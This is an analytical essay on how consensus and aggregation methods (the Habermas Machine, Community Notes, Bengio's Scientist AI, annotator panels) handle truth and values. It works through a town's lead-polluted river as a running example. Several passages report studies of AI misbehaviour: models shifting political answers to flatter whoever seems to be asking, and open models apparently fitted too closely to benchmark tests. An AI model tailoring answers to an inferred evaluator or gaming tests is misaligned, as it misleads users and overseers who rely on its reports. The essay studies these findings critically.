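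The voting rule, the Schulze method, compares drafts in pairs. Suppose nine residents rank drafts that propose closing the factory, keeping it open, or keeping it open with filters. Four rank closure first, filters second and no change last. Four have the opposite order, and one ranks filters first. The draft with filters beats each of the others five to four, so it wins, although only one person ranked it first. When the researchers removed parts of the system to see which mattered, they found that this simulated election contributed most to the high approval of its statements.

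The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom in April and May 2023, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). Participants rated the system's statements higher than those of human mediators for quality, clarity, informativeness and fairness. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that a modest majority, more than 56 per cent, preferred the system's statements. The practical advantage may lie more in speed, since the system produced statements in seconds and human mediators took several minutes.

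Groups were also less divided afterwards. The revised statements won more approval than the first ones, even after the researchers allowed for the extra time and effort people had put into them. The first statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, and the revised ones gave minorities somewhat more weight, so the system seems able to do more than appeal to the majority. The team replicated its findings in a demographically representative sample of the UK population, where opinions in different groups moved in the same direction on some topics. But this replication wasn't independent, and a change of opinion isn't necessarily an improvement, because people can also converge on a mistake.

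*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* describes Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with the freedom of discussion that Habermas valued. On Volpe's reading, Habermas didn't think discussion should aim at consensus. This seems a fair worry about any system that keeps rewriting until people approve. A resident who accepts the filters may have been persuaded, or may just have found nothing better among the drafts.

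### Agreement as evidence

Agreement between opposed groups can be good evidence for much the same reason a confession can. People tend to accept claims too easily when those claims help their own side, so their acceptance is stronger evidence when a claim goes against them.

Suppose each side accepts every note that suits it. When a note goes against them, people accept it 60 per cent of the time if it is accurate and 10 per cent of the time if it isn't. If half of all notes are accurate, approval from the side that a note suits tells us nothing, because that side would have approved anyway. But a note that both sides accept is accurate with a probability of

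0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1) ≈ 0.86.

The test also rejects 40 per cent of the accurate notes, because the side they contradict won't accept them. A stricter rule would probably let through fewer errors but reject more accurate notes. In simulations reported in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that X's algorithm suppressed a substantial share of genuinely helpful notes.

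The Association for Psychological Science's *Crowding Out Falsehoods* describes research in which politically balanced groups of ordinary people identified unreliable news sources almost as well as professional fact-checkers did. Democrats and Republicans each flagged the other side's material too often, but their biases largely cancelled out. The simplified note intercept gives each side equal weight, which has a similar effect.

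This only works for biases that point in opposite directions. Suppose the mother and the welder both read a newspaper that misplaced a decimal point, and so believe the lead is within the limit. Both rate a note quoting the newspaper 1, so its intercept is 0.5, the highest possible in this example. Both rate a note quoting the laboratory's correct figure 0, so its intercept is −0.5, and the algorithm labels it unhelpful. On X, a lone rater who had correctly called it helpful would then lose credit for disagreeing with that label.

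The algorithm can't detect this mistake, because it learns who disagrees with whom from the ratings, and nobody disagreed. If people from another town had rated the notes too, their different answers might have revealed a division that the residents didn't know about. Agreement therefore shows only that a claim is accepted across the divisions within this population. Latent-truth models have the same weakness.

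A true claim can also stay hidden because one side rejects it. Suppose tests show that the factory is the source of the lead. The mother accepts a note reporting the tests and the welder doesn't, so the note's intercept is 0 and it isn't shown, however good the tests are. If the welder later accepts the note, it appears, although nothing about the river or the evidence has changed.

Bridging also doesn't help when nobody writes a correction. Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo (2025), in *Community Notes*, point out that bridging doesn't address biases due to omission. For example, if residents on both sides would rather not discuss an old waste tip, they may not correct any of the posts about it.

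The Habermas Machine has similar limits. Its second model predicts whether people will like a statement, not whether it is true, and no step in the procedure checks facts. If all the opinions assume the newspaper's figure is correct, a statement that also assumes this could easily win. A resident who knows better can object in a critique, which a rating of 0 or 1 doesn't allow, but the revised statement still needs the approval of people who may not believe the objection. A group could also agree on wording vague enough to suit everyone, such as a promise to take clean water seriously. The participants' ratings for informativeness suggest that this wasn't a general problem in the experiments, at least compared with what human mediators wrote.

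### If the aim is trust

Defenders can reply that these systems were never meant to settle what is true. Meta's *Community Notes*, about a similar feature on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, says the company doesn't think it should be "the arbiters of truth" and would rather show people information they find helpful. A correction also achieves little if readers distrust whoever wrote it, and *The trust consensus paradox*, from ISD, a research institute that studies extremism and disinformation, reports that people across the political spectrum seem to trust Community Notes. Tang likewise argues for Polis because it helps people cooperate, not because it proves them right.

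This is a good defence when a group has to decide what to do. If health and livelihoods have no common measure, there may be no true answer about whether to close the factory, and a plan that both sides can accept may be the best available. Even when there is a true answer, a town may need enough agreement to act on it. Tessler and colleagues built their system for such questions.

It is less convincing for corrections of fact. X says that Community Notes aims to "create a better informed world", but people who trust a false note are worse informed than before. Even if X mostly errs by staying silent, silence can mislead readers who expect corrections. Andreou and Sirivianos cite a 2020 experiment by Gordon Pennycook and others in which warnings on some false headlines made false headlines without warnings seem more accurate. If X corrects most scams but few claims about elections, readers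 may assume that an election claim without a note has passed a check.

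## Separating what people say from what is so

If both sides in a town believe a misprinted figure for the lead in their river, bridging can't catch the error. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposes treating a claim as an event that needs explaining. If thirty residents said that the river was safe, the explanation may be that it is safe or that they all read the misprint.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues base a design called Scientist AI on this idea. Its core is a predictor, a neural network that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. Bengio told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that an ordinary language model's answer is still what some person would say, whatever persona a user asks it to adopt.

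### From claims to probabilities

Software first turns raw text into records, a step that Bengio and colleagues call contextualization. If a mother says that the river is unsafe, the software records that she said so, with the place and date. The researchers call this a communication act. The record is true even if she is wrong about the river, just as it is true that the Flat Earth Society's website stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward.

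Other records are factual statements, which describe the world directly. In this design, only measured values, the results of running a computer program, and proofs qualify. Almost everything else people write counts as a communication act.

So far this resembles writing "according to" before every claim, which loses the connections between claims. The next step restores some of them by making the system consider "X is true" as a latent variable whenever a record shows that somebody asserted X, since it might help explain the assertion. A second network, the Explainer, proposes other explanations, such as that the speaker works at the factory. The predictor estimates how probable these explanations are, and the system can average its answer over several sets of them. Reliability models such as Dawid and Skene's give each source fixed error rates, whereas here a reason for speaking can be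 anything that can be stated in a sentence.

Developers would train the predictor towards a Bayesian posterior. They start with a prior over causal models, which are accounts of what causes what, including what causes people to speak. Each model then gains or loses weight according to how well it explains the records:

P(model | records) = P(model) × P(records | model) / P(records).

Nobody can calculate this exactly for so many possible models, so the network learns to approximate it. Bengio and colleagues call the predictor honest because its answers are meant to depend on the prior and the records, and not on what effect the answers will have. An honest answer can still be wrong. More computation brings the predictor closer to the posterior, but if the records are poor, the posterior itself may be far from the truth. (The paper's main theorem is about safety, and bounds the chance that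 training produces a dangerous predictor if such predictors are rare and training doesn't favour them.)

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the system couldn't learn from communication acts alone, mainly because it has to learn the form used to state a fact. It can learn this form from theorems and program results. People can then use the same form to ask about politics or psychology, where nearly every record is of what somebody said.

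### Thirty residents and one measurement

Suppose thirty residents say that a river is safe, where "safe" means only that its lead level is within the legal limit, and a laboratory's instrument gives a reading above that limit. The instrument is right 95 per cent of the time, and before any evidence the river is as likely to be safe as not. The reading alone would reduce the probability that the river is safe to 0.05. How the residents' claims should change that probability depends on why they made them.

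| Why the residents say "safe" | Chance that all thirty say it if the river is safe | Chance if it isn't | Probability that it is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each judges separately and is right 60% of the time | 2 in 10 million | 1 in a trillion | 0.9999 |
| All repeat one newspaper, which is right 60% of the time | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.07 |
| All fear for their jobs and would say it anyway | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |
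| The factory organised them, which it does more often when it has something to hide | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.01 |

To get the last column, we divide the first chance by the second and multiply by the odds that the reading leaves. For the newspaper, this gives

(0.6 / 0.4) × (0.05 / 0.95) ≈ 0.079,

which is a probability of about 0.07. If the residents judge separately, we multiply by 0.6/0.4 thirty times instead of once, and their claims overwhelm the laboratory. If the factory organised them, their agreement makes the river look worse.

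The predictor has to weigh the two explanations. Suppose it initially assigns a 99 per cent probability to the residents having judged separately and 1 per cent to their having repeated the newspaper. Thirty people who judge separately and are each right 60 per cent of the time would almost never all agree, while thirty people repeating a newspaper always do. So if the residents are unanimous, they were almost certainly repeating the newspaper, and the answer is again 0.07. This seems to be an advantage over a majority vote, which treats unanimity as the strongest possible support.

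Bengio applies the same reasoning to the flat Earth. No matter how many people say the Earth is flat, the better explanation may be that they belong to a group with false beliefs, because this also fits what we know about the planet. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that existing language models already reject the flat Earth. Bengio agreed, but said they absorb biases that most people share, and he expected Scientist AI to do so less easily. But it would need evidence against the bias, because otherwise the simplest explanation of what everyone says may be that it is true.

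The starting probabilities can also decide the result. Suppose the residents either tested the water themselves, with kits that are right 95 per cent of the time, or repeated the newspaper. Thirty such kits would all give the right answer about 21 per cent of the time, so unanimity no longer rules out separate judgment. Given the same thirty-one records, a predictor that starts 99 per cent sure that the residents used kits ends with a probability of 0.74 that the river is safe, while one that starts 50 per cent sure ends with 0.10.

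More detail would help. If all thirty spoke on the morning after the newspaper article, copying is more likely. Someone could also ask the residents how they know, but their answers would be communication acts that need explaining too.

Bengio and colleagues intend the prior to be broad and neutral, for example by favouring causal models with short descriptions. But a description's length depends on the language it is written in, which somebody has to choose. A general preference for short descriptions also gives us no estimate of how often people in this town repeat what they read in their newspaper. The predictor could learn about that from records of other towns, if those towns are similar enough.

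### What counts as a fact

The calculation could treat the laboratory's reading as fallible because the record described what the instrument showed, and an instrument can be wrong. If the software had instead recorded "the lead exceeds the limit" as a factual statement, the probability that the river was safe would be zero. Thirty accurate kits couldn't change that, because the mathematics assumes that every factual record is true. If the software had recorded that the laboratory reported a high reading, the laboratory's honesty would also be uncertain.

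All three records describe the same event, and the rule about measured values doesn't clearly distinguish between them. The paper's examples don't settle it either. Bengio and colleagues list "The Earth orbits the Sun" as a verified fact, but they also treat published scientific theories as communication acts, so that the system doesn't have to accept the current consensus. People have to decide where to draw the line between verified facts and communication acts.

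Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a small percentage of errors among the facts wouldn't make much difference. He accepted that scientific observations can be noisy and that an experimenter may have cheated, and suggested that observations might need a form of their own. He is probably right about scattered errors, since other records would outweigh most of them. Errors in the same direction are more dangerous. If all of a regulator's instruments understate pollution and the software enters their readings as facts about rivers, the predictor will have to attribute dead fish to some other cause.

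The paper lists what contextualization must achieve but doesn't provide a finished algorithm. In the interview, Wiblin sketched a quick first version in which language models would label who said what and draw up a list of verified facts, with some human oversight. He suggested that, to be careful, the list could include only things that 99.9 per cent of people would agree with. Bengio replied that this was "exactly the plan", though he may have meant the prototype in general rather than that particular test. If developers used the test, agreement would decide what counts as a fact, which separating claims from facts was supposed to prevent.

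### Claims about what ought to happen

Most of the town's disagreements are about more than lead. Bengio and colleagues consider the objection that their design must assume either that moral claims can be true or that they can't. They reply that it assumes neither. Whatever we think about moral truth, we can all accept that a certain person said "torture is wrong", and the system records only that. They don't promise that the predictor will converge on moral truths, if there are any.

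This is a good answer about the records, but it doesn't settle what happens when the system explains them. Suppose the mother says the factory ought to close. If "the factory ought to close" is one of the latent variables, the system gives it a probability and treats it as something that can be true or false. If it isn't, somebody has classed it with "Red is the best color", which Bengio and colleagues regard as the expression of a preference. The designers might want the system to stay undecided about which kind of statement this is, but each of its variables has to be either true or false.

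If they include a variable for whether the factory ought to close, it's hard to see what evidence would change its probability. Lead in the water explains more than what people say, because it also makes test kits read high and may kill fish. But the mother's fear for her children explains why she wants the factory to close, and a welder's need for wages explains why he doesn't, whether or not it ought to close. If there is nothing else to explain, the probability will stay about where the prior put it. Some moral realists would answer that people sometimes come to believe a practice is wrong because it is wrong. The predictor could assign some probability to that explanation too, but how much would again depend on the prior.

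Words like "safe" cause a milder problem, because residents may mean different things by them. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that when a statement about harm has several meanings, the predictor's answer should move away from 0 and 1. This is suitably cautious, but an answer of 0.5 could then reflect uncertainty about the lead or about the meaning of "safe". The town would have to ask a more exact question to find out which.

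### Whether factual explanations win

The design also needs the predictor to explain what people say mainly by facts about the world, not just by what other people say. Bengio and colleagues assume that with enough data it will, and call this assumption factual latent dominance. They argue that people's beliefs usually have causes in the world, and that one fact can explain many claims. The fact that a compound is poisonous could explain a doctor's warning, a label on a bottle and a complaint in another language. An account that mentions only what people say has to explain each separately.

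This is plausible for lead in a river, but the assumption could be true and still not help the town. A newspaper's misplaced decimal point is also a fact about the world. It may be the best explanation of what thirty residents say, but it tells us very little about the water.

The predictor might also mistakenly learn that "X is true" means "respected sources accept X", since the two explain the records almost equally well if respected sources are right in nearly all of them. Bengio and colleagues think this is unlikely, because a wrong meaning would need a more complicated account to fit the measurements, translations and contradictions along with the original claims. Their argument should hold in chemistry, where experiments sometimes overturn what respected sources believe, but it is weaker for claims about a factory owner's motives, which nobody can measure.

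Wiblin raised a version of this worry with Bengio, saying that what the system learned from mathematics and science might carry over to psychology or might fail there completely. Bengio expected that if it failed, the system would give probabilities far from 0 and 1. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, which is about getting AI systems to reveal what they know, he makes the stronger claim that such a system may withhold knowledge but won't lie, so we can trust it when it is very confident. But a predictor that had learned "respected sources accept X" could, without lying, be very confident and wrong whenever those sources shared a mistake, which would leave the town no better off.

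Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still have to validate these assumptions. They suggest asking about the same claim in both forms, such as "the river is safe" and "a resident said that the river is safe", and checking that the answers are consistent. Researchers could also rephrase or translate a question, or examine the explanations the Explainer proposes.

In the April 2026 interview, Bengio described two kinds of experiment that his nonprofit, LawZero, wanted to run. One would train small models from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. The other would give existing models further training with the new objective, which is cheaper but loses the mathematical guarantees. His team had already found that most openly available models do worse on standard tests after a little further training on anything, probably because their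 developers had fitted them too closely to those tests. This makes it hard to tell whether the new method itself reduces a model's ability. Wiblin reports that critics doubt the approach would be so technically solid in practice and fear it will arrive too late to matter.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), a study of ordinary language models, gives some reason to think the calculations are feasible. It compared the models' probabilities with correct Bayesian answers as evidence came in. The models broke Bayes' rule in both tasks when they answered without step-by-step reasoning, but came close to the exact answer over ten pieces of evidence when they used it. When they could also run code, they handled problems that have no exact formula. However, the study didn't test Scientist AI, and the researchers had a correct answer to compare with. For the thirty residents, the arithmetic is easy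 once we know how likely they were to speak as they did, but nobody has given the town those numbers.

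## How a population's values enter the result, and whether they can be kept out

A short proof shows that, for some biases, no rule can work out from the claims of a town's residents alone why they call the river safe.

### Two worlds with the same claims

Suppose the legal limit for lead is 10 micrograms per litre, and forty residents all report readings of about 8. Their kits may be accurate, in which case the river contains about 8, or every kit may read 5 too low, in which case it contains about 13. The residents make the same claims in both cases, so a rule that uses only those claims must give the same verdict in both, and the verdict will be wrong in one of them. A randomized rule has the same problem. If it returns "within the limit" with probability s for these claims, it is right with probability s if the kits are accurate and 1 − s if they read low, so in at least one case it has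 no more than a 50% chance of being right.

This proves that no such rule is right in every possible world. (Swapping "true" and "false" in a model of agreement also produces two worlds with the same claims.) It doesn't prove that such rules usually fail, since a rule that accepts the residents' claims will usually be right if faulty kits are rare. The argument also applies only if the bias leaves no trace in the claims. If ten of the forty residents had used another make of kit, their readings would have differed from the rest in the world with the faulty kits, and a rule could at least have detected that something was wrong.

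An anchor helps if its result would differ between the two worlds. A laboratory reading of 13 rules out the world where the kits are accurate, and the town can then add 5 to every other reading from those kits. But if the laboratory calibrated its instrument against the same faulty standard the kit manufacturer used, the instrument will read 8 in both worlds, and the argument then applies to the claims and the reading together. Each anchor can rule out some errors, but there is always another error it would not reveal.

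Critics have made a similar point about proposals to train AI systems to say only what trusted evaluators accept as true. In the sixteenth century, they argue, this procedure would have produced a machine that recommended leeches for a fever. Doctors' experience would have seemed to support the advice, since many people recover from fevers regardless of treatment. This is a good objection to any method that relies on agreement alone. Giving more weight to the doctors who agreed most often would have made things worse. But doctors could have checked their belief against patient outcomes, which took careful counting and no new instruments. In the 1830s the Paris physician Pierre Louis compared pneumonia patients bled early with those bled later, and found that bleeding did much less good than his colleagues believed. It is still troubling that we can't easily tell which of our own agreed beliefs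 nobody has tested in this way.

A population's values can change the result even when the facts are the same. Suppose two towns have identical rivers with the same measurements, but one town is full of young families and the other is full of anglers. Most people in the first town call their river unsafe, while most in the second call theirs safe. An aggregate that follows these claims will give different verdicts on the same water, and no laboratory test can show which is correct. If value pluralists are right, neither town is necessarily mistaken. To keep such values out, a designer has to find where they enter, starting with the choice of whom to ask.

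### Who is asked

Developers of chatbots and content filters pay annotators to label examples, for instance by marking whether a post is toxic. Researchers can measure how much the choice of annotators matters by showing the same examples to different groups. In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) did this with 6,822 largely machine-written posts about eight groups, including women, Muslims and Asian people. Six American annotators rated each post, three from the group it concerned and three from outside it. Members and outsiders disagreed about whether a post was toxic in 27.5 per cent of cases. Outsiders usually saw more toxicity than members did, but with posts about Asian people they more often missed harm that members recognised.

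Some of this disagreement must be chance, because two panels of three people from the same group would also differ on many posts. In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), men's and women's majority labels on whether tweets were sexist matched 74 per cent of the time, so they differed about as often as Suvarna's two sides. Yet gender had no significant effect on how people labelled, and differences between the tweets accounted for 92 per cent of the variance. Ethnicity and education did matter, and people with only a high-school education were significantly less likely to call a tweet sexist.

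Individual habits may matter more than group membership. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) found that language models predicted a person's labels better when given the annotator's ID than when given their demographic profile, and that adding the profile to the ID didn't improve the predictions. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) cites an analysis of eight datasets in which age, gender, income, education, politics and location explained only a limited part of the variation between annotators. A town could therefore choose survey respondents who match its census demographics and still miss the differences that affect the answers.

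Even modest differences between groups can carry over into a model. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a chatbot's answers to questions about gender. After allowing for other attributes, the researchers estimated that men rated the answers 18 per cent less toxic than women did, and that Black participants rated them 44 per cent more emotionally aware than White participants did. They then further trained copies of seven language models, each on one group's ratings, using equal numbers of ratings from the groups they compared. Copies trained on women's ratings wrote less toxic text than copies trained on men's, by about 3 percentage points. Copies trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 points higher for emotional awareness than copies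 trained on conservatives'.

This is good evidence that a model picks up the standards of the people who rate its answers. It is weaker evidence about which group's ratings make a model better, because GPT-4o-mini, another language model, did the scoring. If conservatives rate emotional awareness by different standards from those GPT-4o-mini applies, a model trained on their ratings will score worse even if it learned exactly what they meant. GPT-4o-mini's scores agreed with those of human experts 85 per cent of the time, but we would still need to know whose standards the experts used.

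### Which questions and which words

Most residents may say yes when asked whether the factory should stop putting lead in the river, and most of those same residents may say no when asked whether the town should give up its largest employer. Both results reflect what the residents think, and whoever writes the survey can choose which result to get by choosing which question to ask.

Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, put two sets of Swiss political questions to language models. Sixty-six models answered Smartvote, a questionnaire that matches voters with candidates. Leading models voted on 48 national referendums held between March 2021 and March 2026, after reading the government's official summary. Eight models answered both sets. On Smartvote, these eight agreed most with parties on the left and less with parties further right, with an average correlation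 of −0.77 between how far right a party was and how much the models agreed with it. On the referendums the correlation was +0.34, and five of the eight agreed most with Die Mitte, a centrist party.

Barmettler concludes that a model's leaning on abstract questions doesn't predict how it will judge a real proposal. That may be right, but the study tested only eight models, and Smartvote offered four possible answers where the referendums offered two. Some models may also have reproduced results from their training data. GPT-5.4 matched the popular vote 97.9 per cent of the time, which seems too often for political judgment alone. Concrete questions don't always remove the leaning. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) compared models with real votes in parliaments and found the models left-leaning or centrist, with a clear bias against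 right-wing conservative parties.

A set of questions can also be lopsided. The Political Compass Test, which researchers often use on language models, has 62 statements that people agree or disagree with. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) counted 36 statements that lean right and 20 that lean left, so anyone who tends to agree with whatever they read will score slightly to the right.

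Words in a question, such as "unsafe", can also carry values. The philosopher Anna Alexandrova calls claims that use such words "mixed claims" because they are about facts but contain a term whose definition depends on a value judgment. If nearly everyone in a town of anglers calls the river safe because it is safe for an adult in boots, a consensus-seeking model will label it safe, and a visitor may take that to mean it is safe for a toddler.

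Clearer definitions help only partly. Ali and colleagues defined toxicity and their other terms for every participant, yet people still rated the same answer differently in 85.3 per cent of cases, counting any difference on a five-point scale. A vague question may also combine several questions with different answers. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), annotators judged how harmful AI-generated images were, and on average they rated the harm to themselves lower than the harm to others. If they had been asked only whether an image was harmful, each person would have had to decide which kind of harm to rate.

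A town could avoid the word "unsafe" by asking whether the lead in its water exceeds 10 micrograms per litre. That question has a factual answer, but whoever set the limit at 10 weighed children's health against the cost of cleaner water. The value judgment remains, but it is now in a published regulation, where people can see it and argue about it.

### How much evidence is enough

Even if everyone means the same thing by "unsafe", they may need different amounts of evidence before they say it. In a 1953 paper, the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't avoid making value judgments when they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so they must decide whether it is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner thought we should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles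 has no defects. Philosophers now call the chance of making such a mistake inductive risk.

Suppose a town must decide whether to warn swimmers. If p is the probability that the water is dangerous, M the cost of missing a danger and F the cost of a false alarm, then a warning has the lower expected cost when

p × M > (1 − p) × F,

or when p is greater than F / (F + M). If missing a danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the town should warn people once the probability passes 1/10. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it should wait until the probability passes 1/2. A probability of 0.3 therefore leads to opposite verdicts, even for two people who agree completely about the evidence.

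A vote doesn't show whether people differ in their beliefs about the water or in how much risk they accept. Suppose all forty residents put the probability of danger at 0.3. Twenty-five are parents who call the water unsafe at anything above 0.1, and fifteen are anglers who wait for 0.5, so "unsafe" wins by 25 to 15. If the survey had also reached twenty more anglers, "safe" would have won by 35 to 25, even if everyone had given the same probability. Dawid and Skene's method can partly correct for this because it estimates each person's rates of false alarms and missed dangers separately, but it can't detect a low threshold that everyone shares.

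Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists can report the probability of a hypothesis, instead of accepting or rejecting it, and let other people decide what to do. One hypothesis may matter to many decisions, and a mistake may do more harm in some than in others, so no single threshold could suit them all. On this view the town should publish the 0.3. The parents can keep their children out of the water while the anglers wade in, and neither group has to accept the other's values. This is also a good reason for a system such as Scientist AI to give probabilities instead of verdicts.

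Rudner had anticipated this move, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.3 has also accepted a hypothesis, namely that 0.3 is the right probability. Jeffrey's defenders can answer that having a degree of belief isn't the same as accepting a claim about it. Heather Douglas made Rudner's reply harder to answer in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), by looking at decisions scientists make before they calculate anything. In studies of whether dioxin causes cancer, pathologists who examined the same slides of rat liver disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Counting the doubtful slides as tumours raises the risk of a false alarm, and leaving them out raises the risk of missing a real danger.

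A technician in the town has the same problem when a test strip shows a faint line. She could record the strip as doubtful and pass the doubt on, but she can't do that with every small judgment about every sample. Jeffrey's advice still seems to remove most of the difficulty. Someone can calculate the probability twice, once counting all the doubtful strips as positive and once counting them as negative. If the results are 0.28 and 0.33, the technician's values hardly matter to the parents or the anglers. If the results are 0.05 and 0.6, her values matter a great deal, and the town should publish both figures.

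Douglas allows values to affect how much evidence someone demands, but not to take the place of evidence. A mother may reasonably ask for a warning at a probability of 0.1, but her wish to see the factory closed doesn't make the factory any more likely to be the source of the lead.

### Whose reliability is trusted

After collecting labels online, companies often remove annotators whose answers look unusual, because some people click at random to earn money quickly. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) tested several common filters and found that some were far more likely than others to remove honest people who disagreed with the majority. On subjective questions, people who weren't trying often answered less randomly than honest annotators did, for example by repeating a fixed pattern, contrary to what the filters assumed. The filters were about equally accurate at identifying cheats,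 so a company that checked only their accuracy would have no reason to avoid the ones that removed more honest dissenters.

Filtering out unusual answers does the most harm when the minority is right. If thirty-eight residents of a town repeat a newspaper's wrong figure and two have tested the water properly, the filter will remove the two correct answers. The town could instead check people against questions with known answers. That protects dissenters on matters of fact, but any answer key for a question like "is this post toxic?" depends on somebody's judgment.

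Developers face the same choice when they train a chatbot. They often build a reward model, which learns to predict which answers people will prefer and scores the chatbot's answers during training, so its scores affect what the chatbot learns. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, found that reward models matched the opinions of several demographic groups poorly and could systematically reward harmful stereotypes. Instructing the models to follow a particular group's preferences wasn't enough to correct this.

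### Whose opinions language models express

In 2023 Shibani Santurkar and others found that language models' answers to American opinion surveys resembled those of educated liberals more than those of the general public. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) found that models from different parts of the world judged political figures differently, and that the same model judged them differently in different languages.

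Törnberg and Schimmel repeated such tests in April 2026 with six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used 1,540 questions that the Pew Research Center had asked Americans, and measured whether each model's answers were closer to those of Democrats or Republicans. All six models were closer to Democrats on most questions, with shares ranging from 57 to 63 per cent. On the 293 questions that divided the parties most, the shares ranged from 75 to 82 per cent.

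The researchers then changed only who seemed to be asking. On the 500 most divisive questions, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats between 70 and 77 per cent of the time when the asker gave no identity. This fell to between 14 and 43 per cent when the question came from a self-described conservative Republican, and rose to between 85 and 93 per cent when it came from a progressive Democrat. On a smaller set of questions, the researchers also asked the models which answer the person wanted to hear. With no identity given, the models chose the Democrats' preferred answer 75 per cent of the time.

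Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that ordinary tests partly measure how a model adapts its answers to whoever appears to be testing it. The size of the shift supports this, though the researchers accept that some of it probably occurs because models treat the remark about being a Republican as a request for a Republican answer. They also point out that the models that started furthest left shifted right the most. This is weak evidence, because there were only six models and a model that starts further left has more room to move right. Either way, a town that consulted such a model about its factory might get a different answer if the mayor mentioned her party.

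International comparisons also show a shared leaning, but they are less precise than they look. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) asked twelve models ten questions from global values surveys, on subjects such as abortion, national pride and the importance of God, and placed the answers on a map with 88 countries. Two models refused too many questions to be placed. The other ten, including four from China, fell in the half of the map associated with self-expression, which fits earlier findings that models resemble Western populations. But giving the instructions a friendly or combative tone moved one model by 2.4 units, comparable to the distance between some countries.

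For 42 per cent of the combinations of model and question, the variation caused by wording and chance was larger than the typical difference between models. This makes it hard to say which country a particular model resembles. It is less of a problem for the finding that the models share a leaning, because Nguyen and Ahmad compared this variation with differences between models, and a leaning that all models share doesn't affect those differences.

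These surveys can't show where the leaning comes from. A comment on the forum post *Can AI learn human societal norms from social feedback* suggests that models inherit it from the people who write books and web pages, who tend to be educated, fairly young and to some extent European. Feedback given after a model has been trained on that text can also change its politics. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the same model on simulated feedback, one from an audience of 90 per cent Democrats and the other from an audience of 90 per cent Republicans. They then gave both copies 160 divisive questions that were not in the training. The copies chose different answers to 12 per cent of the questions in one family of models, 21 per cent in another and 41 per cent in a third.

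Some of these differences may be accidents of training, because the researchers didn't compare two copies with the same audience. But in all fifteen runs, the copy with the Democratic audience gave answers that Democrats favoured more, which would rarely happen by chance. The audiences were deliberately extreme, and the feedback came from survey data, not real users. But real audiences also differ. In an earlier experiment the researchers cite, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. A company that trains its model on feedback from its own users could therefore make the model partisan without intending to.

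A model's political leaning isn't necessarily an error. If a model agrees with Democrats about whether a chemical causes cancer, only evidence about the chemical can show whether the model is right. If it agrees with them about how much to spend on cleaning rivers, the survey shows whose priorities it expresses, and there may be no correct answer to check it against.

### What the remedies can remove

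Asking more people reduces chance errors, and asking different kinds of people reduces biases that only some groups have, such as the anglers' high threshold. Törnberg and colleagues tested something similar by replacing all of each audience's feedback with feedback from the whole population. The two copies then disagreed on 3.8 per cent of questions instead of 31.9, though this was a single run with a very small model. Their agreement doesn't show that the shared answers were true or fair. If every kit reads 5 too low, using four thousand kits instead of forty gives a more precise average that is still 5 too low. On questions of value, a wider sample replaces a few people's values with an average of many people's, and somebody still has to choose whether to count the town, the county or everyone downstream.

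Helen Longino thinks criticism is the better protection. In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), she argued that evidence supports a hypothesis only given background assumptions, and that those assumptions can contain values. A researcher may not notice her own assumptions, but someone who doesn't share them might. Longino therefore treated objectivity as a property of communities, which are more objective the better they meet four conditions. They need recognised places for criticism and some shared standards that critics can appeal to. Their beliefs must change in response to criticism, and whose arguments get a hearing must not depend on who has power.

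Suppose a chemist takes all her samples from the middle of the river because she assumes the water is well mixed. The plumber objects that the outfall runs along the near bank, where the children swim. In a survey, his objection would be one dissenting answer out of forty. Under Longino's norms, the chemist has to answer it, and the easiest way is to sample the near bank. Criticism can therefore remove a mistake that nearly everyone makes, if one person notices it and the others listen. It can also expose a value judgment that rests on a false belief or is applied inconsistently, but it can't remove an assumption that nobody thinks to question. Criticism is also slow, and a company with money at stake could keep objecting for years. The shared standards do give a community grounds to stop responding to objections it has already answered.

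Sandra Harding thought the usual idea of objectivity was too weak to deal with assumptions that a whole community shares. Scientists who compare their results can find values that differ between them, but not those they have in common. In *Whose Science? Whose Knowledge?* (1991), she proposed starting research from the lives of people outside the dominant group, who may see what its members have no reason to notice. Researchers would also examine their own position as critically as their subject. She called this approach strong objectivity. In the town, a researcher might start with families who eat fish from below the outfall because they can't afford to buy other food, and would then have reason to ask how much lead is in the fish, which the survey left out.

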